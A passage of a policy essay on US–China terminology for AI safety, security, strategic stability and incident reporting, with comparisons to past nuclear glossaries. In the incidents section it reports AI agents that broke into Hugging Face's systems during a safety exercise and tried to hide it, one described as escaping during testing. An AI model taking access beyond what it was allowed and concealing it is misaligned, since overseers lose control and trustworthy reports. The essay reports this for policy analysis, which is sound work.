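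A definition still doesn't help anyone decide which crises to prevent first. In *Steps toward AI governance*, written with American and Chinese members of the dialogue, Sisson focuses on reducing the chance that military AI harms civilians. The reply on the CISS site quotes her as conceding that experts have no accepted way to estimate how likely any kind of AI-powered military crisis is. They also have no method for ranking the possible triggers. The reply puts more weight on the mutual insecurity that makes states build such systems. That emphasis seems right, but it doesn't help an engineer decide which radar software to test.

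### Strategic stability

The five nuclear powers left "strategic stability" out of both editions of the P5 glossary. The American AI experts defined it as an "impermanent condition" in which neither actor has a rational incentive to be the first to use military force against the other.

Such an incentive depends on each side's fears as well as its weapons. Suppose a leader rates peace as a loss of 0, being attacked first as a loss of 100, and attacking first as a loss of 60, because the enemy would hit back. If she puts the chance of an enemy attack at *p*, her average loss from waiting is 100*p*. Attacking first is the better choice when this is greater than 60, so when she thinks an attack is more than 60% likely.

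AI could upset this balance in two ways. A false alarm from an AI warning system could raise *p* above 60%. Or better AI surveillance could find the enemy's hidden missiles, which would weaken the retaliation and reduce the loss from attacking first to, say, 20. A 20% suspicion would then be enough to justify attacking first. These numbers are invented and real leaders don't calculate like this, but the example shows how two rational governments could lose strategic stability without either becoming more aggressive.

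A launch that nobody decided on is harder to fit into the American definition of strategic stability. Software could fire a missile by itself when no actor had an incentive to launch one, so the definition could still be met until the missile exploded. The experts covered that danger under "out of control AI-powered military crisis".

The American definition is also broader than many nuclear specialists would expect, because it refers to any military force. Under this definition, strategic stability would be lost if Beijing saw an advantage in a limited conventional attack on American forces near Taiwan, even if neither side had any reason to use a nuclear weapon.

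In another respect it is narrower. Ding and Jiang (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, a Chinese journal article on American military AI and US–China strategic stability, divide the concept into crisis stability and arms-race stability. Crisis stability is close to the American experts' definition, and the article argues that American military AI threatens it by encouraging pre-emptive nuclear strikes. Arms-race stability concerns whether each side feels driven to keep building. Here the authors expect American AI to set off a new arms race, make the technology harder to control and leave both arsenals less transparent. (They recommend that China respond partly by improving its own AI-enabled forces, which an American could easily describe as the other half of the race.)

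If both countries doubled their well-hidden nuclear forces over ten years, neither would gain a reason to strike first. That would be strategic stability under the American definition but not under Ding and Jiang's, which also rules out arms races. Many American arms-control specialists also include arms races in the concept, so the disagreement isn't purely national. An American official proposing a joint statement on "strategic stability" would therefore have to specify whether it covers the size of the arsenals. China has been expanding its arsenal and has never agreed to limit it.

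## Proposals for a US–China lexicon of AI safety terms

"Strategic stability" gained another meaning in 2026. When Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, he spoke of building a "constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Two Chinese scholars in the same article connected the phrase with trade and Taiwan. Xi seems to have meant a steady relationship in general, but an American who had learned the term from the Brookings glossary would expect him to be discussing who might strike first.

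Some experts want the United States and China to agree on what terms mean, especially in AI safety, before officials have to rely on them. The result could be a joint glossary, like the 2008 one on nuclear security, or something less formal. Nobody seems to have published a full plan that lists the terms and the people who would define them.

### Who has asked for shared terms

Xiao Qian of CISS has been the most persistent advocate of a US–China lexicon. Her mention of the P5 glossary at the 2025 webinar is still the clearest case of someone citing the nuclear example, but she made it during a discussion and did not propose a plan.

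She returned to the subject on May 12, 2026, the day before Trump arrived in Beijing for an earlier meeting with Xi. According to a newsletter article, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, she called a sweeping framework for AI cooperation "unrealistic" and suggested four narrower kinds of work: technical exchanges on evaluating AI systems, joint exercises to rehearse AI emergencies, "dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks", and ways to communicate about incidents. Terminology was only part of one item, but the others partly depend on it. Two teams can't usefully compare their tests for "loss of control" if only one of them counts a misbehaving customer-service bot as an example.

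Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, went further that September and proposed risk categories. She took them from the International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries: misuse by nonstate actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks such as the effect on jobs. She also hoped the two governments could converge on "risk classification", testing methods, and incident reporting.

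Like the 2008 teams, Xiao borrowed from an international document, the International AI Safety Report, so that neither side would have to accept the other's scheme. But she narrowed the first category. The report's version covers malicious use by anyone, while hers covers only nonstate actors, so it excludes a government that uses AI to attack a power grid. That is probably realistic for talks between two governments that won't discuss their own hacking.

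Xiao's scheme would settle one of the disputes over risk terms. Li Qiang's paper for CISS treats a terrorist getting weapons instructions from a chatbot as loss of control, while Xiao's categories treat it as misuse, as most English speakers would. Both authors published through CISS, so the Chinese side would need to resolve its own differences before agreeing on terms with the Americans.

*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, an Oxford report by Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025), compared over 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries to find topics on which they already had common ground. It recommended official talks on dangerous capabilities and on keeping them from nonstate actors, talks on technical standards, industry discussions on how to label AI-generated content, and unofficial dialogues on newer approaches to safety, but it did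 not recommend a glossary.

The proposed standards talks come closest to a shared lexicon, because standards committees normally define their terms before they set requirements. Siddiqui and colleagues suggested reliability, robustness and adversarial testing (trying to make a system fail on purpose) as subjects, with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) as one possible venue. ISO published a standard on AI terminology in 2022, and both countries' standards bodies belong to the committee that wrote it. Since the two countries already have a forum for defining engineering terms such as "robustness", a US–China lexicon would add more by defining the terms that diplomats and military officers use.

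A lexicon would also help with research like the Oxford team's. Anyone looking for common ground in Chinese and American documents has to decide whether a Chinese demand that AI be 可控 (*kekong*) and an American demand that it be "controllable" mean the same thing. The Brookings and CISS teams understood "control" so differently that some of the apparent agreement between the two countries may be only shared wording.

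The firmest commitment to shared terminology is the work already under way. Brookings promised in 2024 to keep publishing its glossary in installments as a contribution to public knowledge, and by 2026 Tsinghua CISS counted three terminology reports from each side. The two teams publish parallel glossaries, though, and neither seems to have announced a plan to merge them. If they merged them, they could start with the risk terms they proposed in Munich but left undefined.

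### One Chinese word for safety and security

Even the word "safety" in the title of a lexicon of AI safety terms would cause difficulty, because the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called on the two countries to guard against the "safety risks" of AI, according to Global Times. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which reported what must be the same remark as a call to "prevent security risks associated with AI". The Chinese phrase was almost certainly 安全风险 (*anquan fengxian*), which can correctly be translated either way.

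The two English versions refer to different problems. "AI safety" usually means keeping AI systems from doing harm that nobody intended, for instance because a system malfunctions, pursues the wrong goal or escapes human control. "AI security" usually means protecting AI systems from attackers, such as spies who steal models or hackers who corrupt training data. An American official preparing for talks on safety risks would bring scientists who study how models behave, but for talks on security risks would more likely bring cybersecurity and intelligence staff.

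Nuclear specialists had the same trouble, as the 2008 glossary shows. Its English title uses "Nuclear Security", but its Chinese title, 核安全术语 (*he anquan shuyu*), could equally mean "nuclear safety terms". The Chinese cataloguing record places the book under nuclear engineering safety, which concerns preventing reactor accidents, although the book is about deterrence and missile inspections.

Chinese specialists later used 核安保 (*he anbao*) for nuclear security and kept 核安全 for nuclear safety, as the P5 glossary does, but the separation is still incomplete. Chinese officials called the Nuclear Security Summits 核安全峰会, where 核安全 means "nuclear security", although the same term means "nuclear safety" in the 核安全法, China's 2017 law on preventing nuclear accidents.

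AI specialists could follow the nuclear field and translate "security" as 安保, but the word fits AI badly. In everyday Chinese, 安保 refers to guarding places and people, so 人工智能安保 sounds like a product for security guards, perhaps a facial recognition camera. AI also has no agency comparable to the IAEA, which publishes in both English and Chinese and often uses "safety" and "security" in the same sentence. The IAEA's translators had to find two words, and they probably did more than any glossary to spread the distinction.

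It may be better to add a word to *anquan* (安全), which can mean either safety or security, than to replace it. Chinese engineers already write 功能安全 ("functional safety") when they mean that a car's brakes work as designed, and 网络安全 ("cybersecurity") when they mean that the car is protected against hacking. A lexicon could recommend such compounds wherever the difference matters and keep plain 安全 for sentences that cover both meanings.

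Many Chinese sentences do cover both safety and security, as in China's governance framework for AI. Its official English title is *AI Safety Governance Framework*, but the committee that issued it sets cybersecurity standards. The first edition, from 2024, lists bias and unreliable answers, which English speakers would call safety risks, alongside stolen models and hidden backdoors, which they would call security risks. It also lists the risk that other countries could use export restrictions to cut off China's supply of chips and software. The English translation therefore treats American export controls as an "AI safety" risk, which very few American safety researchers would expect from the title.

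English usage is changing too. On February 14, 2025, the day the Brookings and CISS teams finished their session on risk terms in Munich, the British government announced that its AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ministers wanted it to focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or free speech. That June, the US Commerce Department renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that uses neither "safety" nor "security". The American change is easy to convey in Chinese, but the British one needs an explanation because the natural translation of both British names is 人工智能安全研究所.

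Chinese authors who write in English sometimes avoid choosing between "safety" and "security" by using both. In her September article, Xiao repeatedly writes "AI safety and security", even when describing two American documents that she says were about AI security. Using both words is safe for translators and convenient for diplomats, but it leaves unclear which problem she means each time.

Translating a term as "security" or "safety" sometimes changes the tone of an argument. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned in May 2026 that "AI security" shouldn't become an all-purpose excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or the movement of scientists, according to the newsletter that reported Xiao's proposal. In this translation she is criticizing governments that cite national security, but with "AI safety" she would have seemed to be attacking the people who study dangerous AI.

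### What an entry for "AI safety" might look like

The entry below lists several meanings under one translation, as the 2008 teams did for "active defense". It is only an illustration, and nobody on either side has agreed to it.

| English | Chinese |
|---|---|
| **AI safety** | **人工智能安全** (*rengong zhineng anquan*) |
| 1. Preventing AI systems from causing harm that nobody intended, including harm from a system that pursues the wrong goal or escapes human control. (Common in English-language research.) | 1. 防止人工智能系统造成无人有意为之的危害,包括系统追求错误目标或脱离人类控制所造成的危害。(常见于英语研究文献。) |
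| 2. Sense 1, and also preventing people from using AI to cause serious harm, for example by making weapons. (Common among AI companies and in some English-speaking governments.) | 2. 除第1义外,还包括防止有人利用人工智能造成严重危害,例如制造武器。(常见于人工智能企业和部分英语国家政府。) |
| 3. Protecting AI systems, and the people, society and state that AI affects, from accident, misuse, attack and the loss of essential supplies. (Common in Chinese government documents.) | 3. 保护人工智能系统以及受其影响的个人、社会和国家,使其免受事故、滥用、攻击和关键供应中断的危害。(常见于中国政府文件。) |
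| Note: The Chinese term also translates "AI security". A translator working into English should state which sense applies. | 注:该中文词也可译为 AI security。译成英文时,应说明所指含义。 |
| Refer to "AI security", "loss of control". | 参见"AI security"、"失控"。 |

The two teams could quickly agree on the heading, but the numbered senses would take much longer. The Americans would first have to agree among themselves, because English speakers disagree about whether "safety" includes misuse. Some researchers accept only sense 1, which excludes it. The UK's AI Safety Institute worked on misuse both before and after it was renamed the AI Security Institute, which suggests that at least one government used "safety" in sense 2 and then decided that "security" described the same work better.

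Sense 3 would be the most contentious because of its last few words, "loss of essential supplies", which an American committee might refuse to endorse and a Chinese one might insist on. To make agreement easier, the parentheses attribute the sense to Chinese government documents. The Americans could then agree that China uses the term this way and still reject the idea that an export rule threatens anybody's safety.

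The teams would also have trouble finding a source to borrow from. In 2008 they preferred international documents, and the obvious one for AI is the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which China, the United States and 27 other signatories discussed AI safety at length. But the declaration doesn't define "safety", which probably made it easier to sign.

### A dialogue with two names

While experts discussed a lexicon, the two governments began official talks and disagreed about what to call them. Officials had met about AI only once, in Geneva in May 2024. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected it to begin within four to eight weeks, but in September Xiao still described it as a future event.

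Xi then visited Washington late that month. The White House announced that the two sides would create a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which would meet by November, and a channel for reporting "SI incidents" to each other. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the governments promised to speed up their work on communication in military crises.

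Beijing confirmed the talks and the channel but not the name. Its statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China "respects the US side's wording" and that everyone could keep discussing the matter and "seek consensus" as the technology develops. Two days later, another spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the talks "the artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

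This resembles the 1979 communiqué with the roles reversed. Washington then acknowledged a Chinese position without endorsing it, and the Chinese text made this sound like agreement. In 2026 Beijing respected an American wording without adopting it, and the White House reported this as agreement. The word matters much less this time, and both governments can tolerate the mismatch. It could still cause confusion because researchers already use "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses humans at nearly everything. Chinese writers usually call that 超级智能 (*chaoji zhineng*), a different term from 人工智能, ordinary AI.

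A Chinese translator who receives an American note about an "SI incident" therefore has to know who wrote it. A White House official may use SI to mean any AI system, including a faulty chatbot, while an American researcher would mean something that could end human control of the world. The new usage has already spread beyond the White House. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the US government's international broadcaster VOA, calls Hugging Face, a website where programmers share AI models, an "SI platform", so it has to call the subject of the talks "advanced super intelligence". A lexicon could explain the difference in one short note, if the American side were willing to record that its president uses the term differently from the specialists.

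Definitions don't seem to be on the official agenda. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgment in command, and he mentioned the incident channel. He didn't bring up terminology, though it would fit easily under preventing misunderstandings.

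KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details. He had told NBC that both leaders favored at least minimal guardrails. Asked what that meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece. The reports from Shenzhen describe the leaders' meeting, and it's unclear whether officials also held the formal round planned for November.

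### What the leaders agreed about human control

The most substantial result from Shenzhen may be an understanding about AI and military force, which depends heavily on terms that neither government has defined. Bessent told CNBC that both leaders agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he said AI shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions" and that no major operation should start without a human involved.

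These are different rules. The drone described earlier is sent by an operator to look for air-defense radars and picks its own target two hours later. If humans must take part in *any* military decision, the drone breaks the rule when it chooses a radar. If humans must be involved only in starting a *major* operation, the drone complies, because a person launched it and attacking a single radar is hardly a major operation. Bessent was speaking on television and may not have intended either sentence as the text of an agreement, but they are the most detailed public descriptions of what the leaders agreed.

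The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. In the Global Times version, Xi said that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", a sentence that doesn't mention military decisions. Xi had used nearly the same words in a speech in Shanghai in July, which Xiao quotes. He may have repeated his usual position to Trump, and Bessent may have taken it as a new commitment about weapons. Or the leaders may have discussed military decisions at length and Chinese media left this out. Either way, anyone who wants to hold the two governments to the understanding would first have to find out what each of them means by "involved", "major" and "control". The definitions of human control that the Brookings and CISS teams wrote in 2024 didn't match.

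### What counts as an incident

Officials can't use the incident channel without deciding what to report, which is the strongest practical argument for at least a short lexicon. Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify. VOA asked three American experts, and each gave a different answer.

- **Paul Triolo**, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the trigger to be an AI agent that gains unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country.
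- **Kyle Chan** of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
- **Melanie Sisson**, also of Brookings, divided incidents into accidents or unexpected behavior during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of these definitions. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models got into the company's systems during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done. This meets Triolo's description, although he might not expect Washington to call Beijing about it, since the intruders and the victim were both American. It fits Sisson's first category well but probably doesn't meet Chan's standard, because no hospital or power plant stopped working. All three are well-informed people from the same country, and Chinese officials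 would presumably add definitions of their own.

VOA and Xiao describe that event differently. VOA reports that hundreds of agents "penetrated" a platform, which sounds like a security breach. Xiao writes that an OpenAI agent "escaped" during testing and that people contained it with the help of a Chinese model, which sounds like a safety failure. The Chinese term 安全事件 (*anquan shijian*) would cover both. If an American form had separate boxes for safety and security incidents, a Chinese official would have to make a distinction that their own report may not contain.

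Triolo also pointed out that before the two governments can agree on a threshold for notifying each other of serious incidents, each needs a domestic system that requires AI companies to report such incidents to it. Part of the vocabulary would therefore come from national reporting rules, and negotiators would have to match legal terms that each country's legislators and ministries had written for their own purposes. It would be easier to compare the rules while they are still drafts.

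### The American and European list

The United States has already written a joint list of AI terms with the European Union. Experts from both sides produced the *EU–U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) for the Trade and Technology Council, a forum where the two tried to coordinate their technology policies. The first edition had 65 terms. In April 2024 the experts revised 24 of them and added 13 more.

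This was an official joint glossary, closer in status to the P5 volumes than to anything from Brookings and CISS. It took months, while the P5 working group needed years for each edition, but the conditions were much easier. The experts worked in English, so they didn't have to find a match for a term like *anquan*. The two sides were also allies that wanted companies to be able to use similar methods for managing AI risks on both sides of the Atlantic, and both gained from matching definitions. China and the United States have much less AI trade to ease, and each is trying to prevent some of it.

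The list also depended on a political forum, and the meeting at which its second edition appeared seems to have been the council's last. The EU's AI Act, which became law a few months later, has its own binding definitions, and companies have to consult those to find out whether a product is an "AI system" under European law. A US–China lexicon attached only to the new dialogue would have the same weakness, and US–China relations go through bad periods more often than US–EU relations do. The unofficial teams have at least kept meeting since 2019, under three American administrations.

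### The objections

Some of the vocabulary changes faster than committees can define it. The 2008 glossary was printed two years after the decision to produce it. In the two years after the first Brookings–Tsinghua glossaries, two governments renamed their AI safety institutes, a president renamed AI, and the Pentagon received orders to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The American and European experts had to revise more than a third of their definitions within a year.

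But they did revise them, and an online glossary makes revision easier. Each sense of a word could be listed with a date and the name of whoever uses it, so that an entry from 2024 remains a correct record of usage in 2024. The words that cause the most trouble between the two countries are also fairly old. Chinese had one word for both safety and security long before language models existed, and people will still argue about "control" and "incident" after today's technical jargon has fallen out of use. A joint team could leave the names of techniques to ISO and concentrate on a few dozen of these older words.

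A more serious worry is that governments would use the definitions against each other. If an American team accepted that AI safety includes a secure supply of chips, Chinese officials could quote the entry the next time Washington tightened its export controls. In 2026, for example, the Commerce Department issued new limits on remote access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. If a Chinese team accepted a definition of "safe" that referred to American tests, Washington could use it to keep Chinese models out of foreign markets. Cai has this danger in mind when she writes that China won't accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone.

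Both governments already act in ways that justify the worry. Xiao cites American restrictions on Chinese robots and power equipment, which officials defended on cybersecurity grounds. Xiao also cites a report in a Chinese government database of a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba stopped its staff from using Claude. Some of these concerns may be well founded, but a word that can keep a competitor's product out of a market has commercial value, so both sides will be careful how they define it.

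Some American experts would keep such matters out of the talks. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes limiting the official dialogue to a modest exchange of technical practices that excludes export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. That may well work for a discussion of testing methods, but not for a dictionary entry, because an honest description of how Chinese officials use 人工智能安全 has to mention supply chains. The entry should report their usage and attribute it to them. A disclaimer like the one in the P5 glossary would also help, as would unofficial authors, because neither government would have to defend their definitions.

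The complaint that work on words may replace work on risks is harder to answer. Officials have few hours together and may not get many more. In a survey described in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, specialists in US–China relations gave only two subjects a better than even chance of a productive official dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software. (Participants in Track II dialogues were more hopeful about nearly everything.) If the chances are that poor, a meeting about definitions may displace one of the few useful things the two sides could have done. A glossary is also tempting for officials who want a result to announce, as the five nuclear powers found.

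Xiao's own analysis partly supports this objection. She writes that the main obstacles to cooperation against misuse are "less technical than political". Where the two governments understand each other and still disagree, better definitions won't help. That seems a good reason to save officials' time for other things and leave most of the work on terminology to Track II teams, which have met for years.

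The incident channel is the exception, because using it depends on both sides understanding the same terms. Suppose an American official sends a message about "a loss of control incident involving an SI system". A Chinese counterpart could take this to mean that a machine far more intelligent than any human has escaped, or that a shopping bot has ignored its instructions. Both sides need to agree on three or four terms beforehand, which technical staff could do in a few days.

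## What use was made of the glossaries

No one has shown what the existing glossaries achieved, which makes the proposals for an AI lexicon harder to judge. Their authors have praised the glossaries, but outside evidence is scarce, and some apparent evidence is only a later event on the same subject. A glossary could plausibly have four effects, each of which would produce different evidence.

| Effect | What would show it | What is easy to mistake for it |
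|---|---|---|
| The people who write it learn something | A participant names a belief they gave up | General praise from the authors |
| Interpreters, translators and scholars use it | An interpreter's account, or a translation that follows its entries | Copies online, or articles that only mention it |
| Later talks adopt its terms | Minutes or agreed texts that use its definitions | Later talks on the same topic |
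| Governments change what they say or do | A draft, memo or memoir that traces the change to it | A government statement that came afterward |

### The review of the 2008 glossary

In their preface, Lu and Tian said the two committees would formally review the list of terms about a year after publication. They also intended to update the online version routinely, showing each change alongside the original text, and said an expanded book might follow. The National Academies planned to discuss how both countries were using key terms in current policy and to assess the project's impact.

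Some of this happened. The Academies' project page lists "reviews of impact" and the addition of a small number of terms among the follow-on activities, but it doesn't name the terms or give the reviews' findings. The Academies don't seem to have published a review or a second edition. A published review could have recorded who was using the glossary while people still remembered.

The online versions are hard to trace too. Lu and Tian gave two web addresses, one for each side, and Physics Today printed a third in January 2009. The project page doesn't record what became of these versions or where the added terms appeared. The original book is still easy to find, because the National Academies Press offers it as a free download and the Nuclear Threat Initiative hosts a copy. There is no sign of how many people consult it.

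### What the authors say they learned

The best-known praise for the 2008 glossary is Raymond Jeanloz's remark that the process was "enormously useful". Jeanloz chaired CISAC and was a member of the American team, and he made the remark in the weeks after publication, when most people in his position would have praised it. He was probably sincere, but he didn't describe a specific misunderstanding that the work had cleared up.

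"Assassin's mace" (*shashou jian*) is better evidence because the Chinese team changed its position on a specific term. American writers use the phrase for a Chinese strategy of defeating a stronger enemy with a sudden technological blow, particularly if the United States intervenes in a war over Taiwan. Lu told Physics Today that the Chinese team first dismissed it as American jargon, but agreed to include it after learning that former president Jiang Zemin had used it in a speech.

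The published entry defines the term as a metal weapon thrown unexpectedly and as a metaphor for a special skill used at a critical moment. The Americans got the term into the glossary, but the definition leaves out the military strategy that made them want it there. A reader who has only the book would not know about that strategy or the participants' argument over it.

The project could also influence government through people who had worked on it. Anne Harrington, who staffed the project as CISAC's director, took a senior nonproliferation post in October 2010 at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which had paid for the glossary. No public evidence shows that the project changed a decision there.

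### Who used the 2008 glossary

The clearest use was in other unofficial talks. David Santoro of the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, wrote in WMD Junction's *Coming to Terms with Nuclear Terms* that regular dialogues on nuclear definitions were building on the 2008 glossary. His institute, the US Naval Postgraduate School and the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies were holding them. Santoro was describing his employer's work, but he had no obvious reason to give another organization's book undeserved credit.

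*US-China Strategic Dialogue, Phase VI* (Lindsey, Glosny and Twomey, 2011) reports that terminology was the centerpiece of one such meeting, in Honolulu in June 2011. Small groups discussed terms including "arms race", "crisis stability", "strategic stability", "verification" and "lean and effective", China's description of its own nuclear force, and then presented the results to everyone. Christopher Twomey had also reviewed the 2008 glossary, so the two projects had at least one person in common.

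The meeting also included people the 2008 teams had lacked. Four of the nine Chinese participants were senior officers, one of them retired. This was the largest military delegation China had sent to that series. The officers contradicted each other in open session, which a committee with a text to sign would probably have tried to avoid. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for the meeting, and the project cost about $179,000. Some American officials evidently thought terminology was worth more money, but the need to discuss these words at length suggests that the 2008 entries hadn't settled their meanings.

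The most useful outside assessment is by Wheeler (2014), in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, a study for an American research institute that works for the Pentagon. He judged that a definition of a sentence or so couldn't adequately explain a concept such as deterrence, so discussing the definitions had been useful. He found it unclear what status the glossary had in China, or whether it had corrected any Chinese misperceptions of American policy.

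Wheeler also gives the best support for the claim that the 2008 glossary helped produce the P5 glossary. Chinese participants told Americans several times that the experience had paved the way for China to lead the official project. But Wheeler doesn't name these participants, and they gave the same credit to terminology sessions in the Pentagon-funded talks.

Such a book was needed. According to Wheeler, most Americans at these talks didn't speak or read Chinese, and the Chinese participants' English often wasn't good enough for long discussions of complex nuclear issues. Organizers hired interpreters for the formal sessions but usually not for meals. No public account describes an interpreter preparing with the 2008 glossary or a translator choosing a word because of it. But interpreters rarely publish their working notes, so the lack of such accounts is little evidence of whether the glossary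 was used.

Wheeler and the other specialists who discuss the 2008 glossary treat it as an episode in US–China relations and don't rely on it to define terms. A dictionary has succeeded when people cite it for a definition without discussing the dictionary itself, and the glossary doesn't seem to have reached that point.

### Two Chinese words for deterrence

The most serious criticism of the 2008 glossary is that it recorded the vocabulary of the wrong Chinese experts. In *Chickens Talking With Ducks*, Kulacki compared the glossary's terms with those in a classified textbook for the Second Artillery, the branch of the Chinese military that then operated the country's land-based nuclear missiles. Kulacki ran the China program of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group.

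The glossary translates "deterrence" as *weishe*, the word that Chinese arms control experts use. According to Kulacki, the Second Artillery used *ezhi* for deterrence and *weishe* for coercion, so a translator who trusted the glossary could badly misread its textbook. One section discusses lowering the threshold for nuclear *weishe*. Translating the word there as "deterrence" could suggest that China might use nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Kulacki translates it as "coercion" and points out that the lowest threshold in that section is a public announcement of targets. The textbook repeats that China would launch only after a nuclear attack.

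The difference arose because the two Chinese groups had never worked together on terminology. China's arms control experts had imported their vocabulary to talk with foreigners, while the Second Artillery developed its own for training. Li and Kulacki (2011) described the result at a public event, in *Making the U.S.-Chinese Nuclear Dialogue Effective*. American analysts found that Chinese military texts didn't match what they heard in meetings, and some suspected that China had a secret policy. Kulacki thinks both Chinese groups were describing the same policy in different words.

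The teams also failed to agree on "limited deterrence". Some American analysts use the term for a force that could fight a nuclear war by striking the enemy's weapons, whereas "minimal deterrence" threatens retaliation against cities, leaders or industry. An American team member had found "limited deterrence" in Chinese military writing and based an interpretation of Chinese policy on it. (Kulacki's article doesn't name him, but he was almost certainly Alastair Iain Johnston, who had published on the subject in the 1990s.) The Chinese team replied that the term wasn't authoritative and that the American definition didn't describe China's policy.

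That is a failure of the text, but the discussion behind it may have been one of the project's more informative. The Americans learned that their counterparts rejected a label that some American analysts had used as the basis for a theory of Chinese strategy. They then had to judge whether the Chinese scientists were right about their own military. An entry giving both views, like the one on "active defense", would have left readers to weigh the disagreement themselves.

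Confusion over deterrence continued. When American nuclear specialists visited Beijing in September 2012, both sides generally agreed that they still lacked a shared conceptual framework, according to Wheeler. Most of the Chinese experts equated "strategic stability" with nuclear parity and mutually assured destruction, and considered both wrong for China. *US-China Strategic Nuclear Terminology*, published in The Diplomat in 2016, listed terms critical to the two countries' differences that the P5 glossary left out, including "deterrence" and "compellence."

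The Star's *As US rivalry intensifies, Chinese strategists call for new approach* (2024) quoted a strategist who said the two sides had realized through years of unofficial dialogue that they didn't even agree on what "deterrence" means. The 2008 teams had already defined both "deterrence" and "compellence". Their entries probably hadn't reached the people who needed them, and a short definition probably couldn't resolve a disagreement about theory.

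### The AI glossaries since 2024

The main evidence of what the AI glossaries achieved also comes from the people who made them, much of it from the Brookings webinar of January 2025. Colin Kahl said the lack of shared definitions had limited how precisely the teams could understand each other. Dong Ting said the terminology group had created "conceptual meeting points" when other US–China discussions were becoming harder. Xiao Qian believed the dialogue had built understanding and trust among the experts, but conceded that political tension had limited its progress. She was speaking about the whole dialogue, of which the glossary was one part.

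These speakers know best what happened in the dialogue, and it's reasonable to believe they learned from each other. But one of the organizers hosted the event where they spoke, and the founder of the foundation that paid for the dialogue gave the opening remarks. None of the speakers described a misreading that the glossary had corrected.

Official texts contain little evidence that the AI glossaries were used. The most prominent new term in the official talks, "super intelligence", came from Trump. Even Xiao took her proposed risk categories from an international report rather than from the definitions her own center had helped produce.

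It's less clear how much researchers and other unofficial dialogues have used the definitions. The first texts appeared only in August 2024. A scholar could also borrow a definition of "human-machine interaction" without affecting government policy.

### The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons

The strongest claim for the AI glossary concerns a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Lima on November 16, 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both presidents agreed on the need to "maintain human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese government's summary made the same point, the newspaper Dawn reported. It was the first time China had made such a statement, and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it an important first step, according to The Public's Radio's *Biden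 and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

At the webinar two months later, Kahl said that the unofficial dialogue had identified the same principle as an area of agreement and that its members were proud the presidents had endorsed it. He did not claim that the dialogue caused the statement, but Andrew Forrest, whose foundation funded the work, said that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

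The dates don't support Forrest's version very well. Brookings reported a common understanding on human control of nuclear weapons in the spring of 2024, when the teams had discussed only six glossary terms together. They didn't publish the glossary until August. Brookings also listed the nuclear point separately from the plan for a glossary. The principle can't have come from the published glossary, though it could have come out of earlier arguments about terms.

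Other parts of the dialogue are more likely sources. Jacquelyn Schneider said that her first set of hypothetical scenarios included one on AI and nuclear use. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, recalled that when the teams worked through such scenarios, nearly everyone kept stressing the need to keep humans in control. Discussing how a war might start by accident seems more likely to lead to that conclusion than comparing definitions.

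The Chinese team's published account is more reserved. Tsinghua CISS's April 2024 interim report lists consensus on several AI risks and describes the work on terms and scenarios, but doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Perhaps the team considered the subject too sensitive while their government had no public position on it. If so, the experts had reached a view before Beijing was ready to state it, which would fit the idea that the dialogue helped prepare the official position.

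A simpler explanation is that the United States asked for the statement. It had adopted the principle for its own forces in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and American officials publicly urged China and Russia to match it in May 2024. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) reported that the agreement came after months of resistance. Official pressure could have produced the statement without help from scholars, or it could have worked partly because Chinese scholars had already told their government that the idea was harmless.

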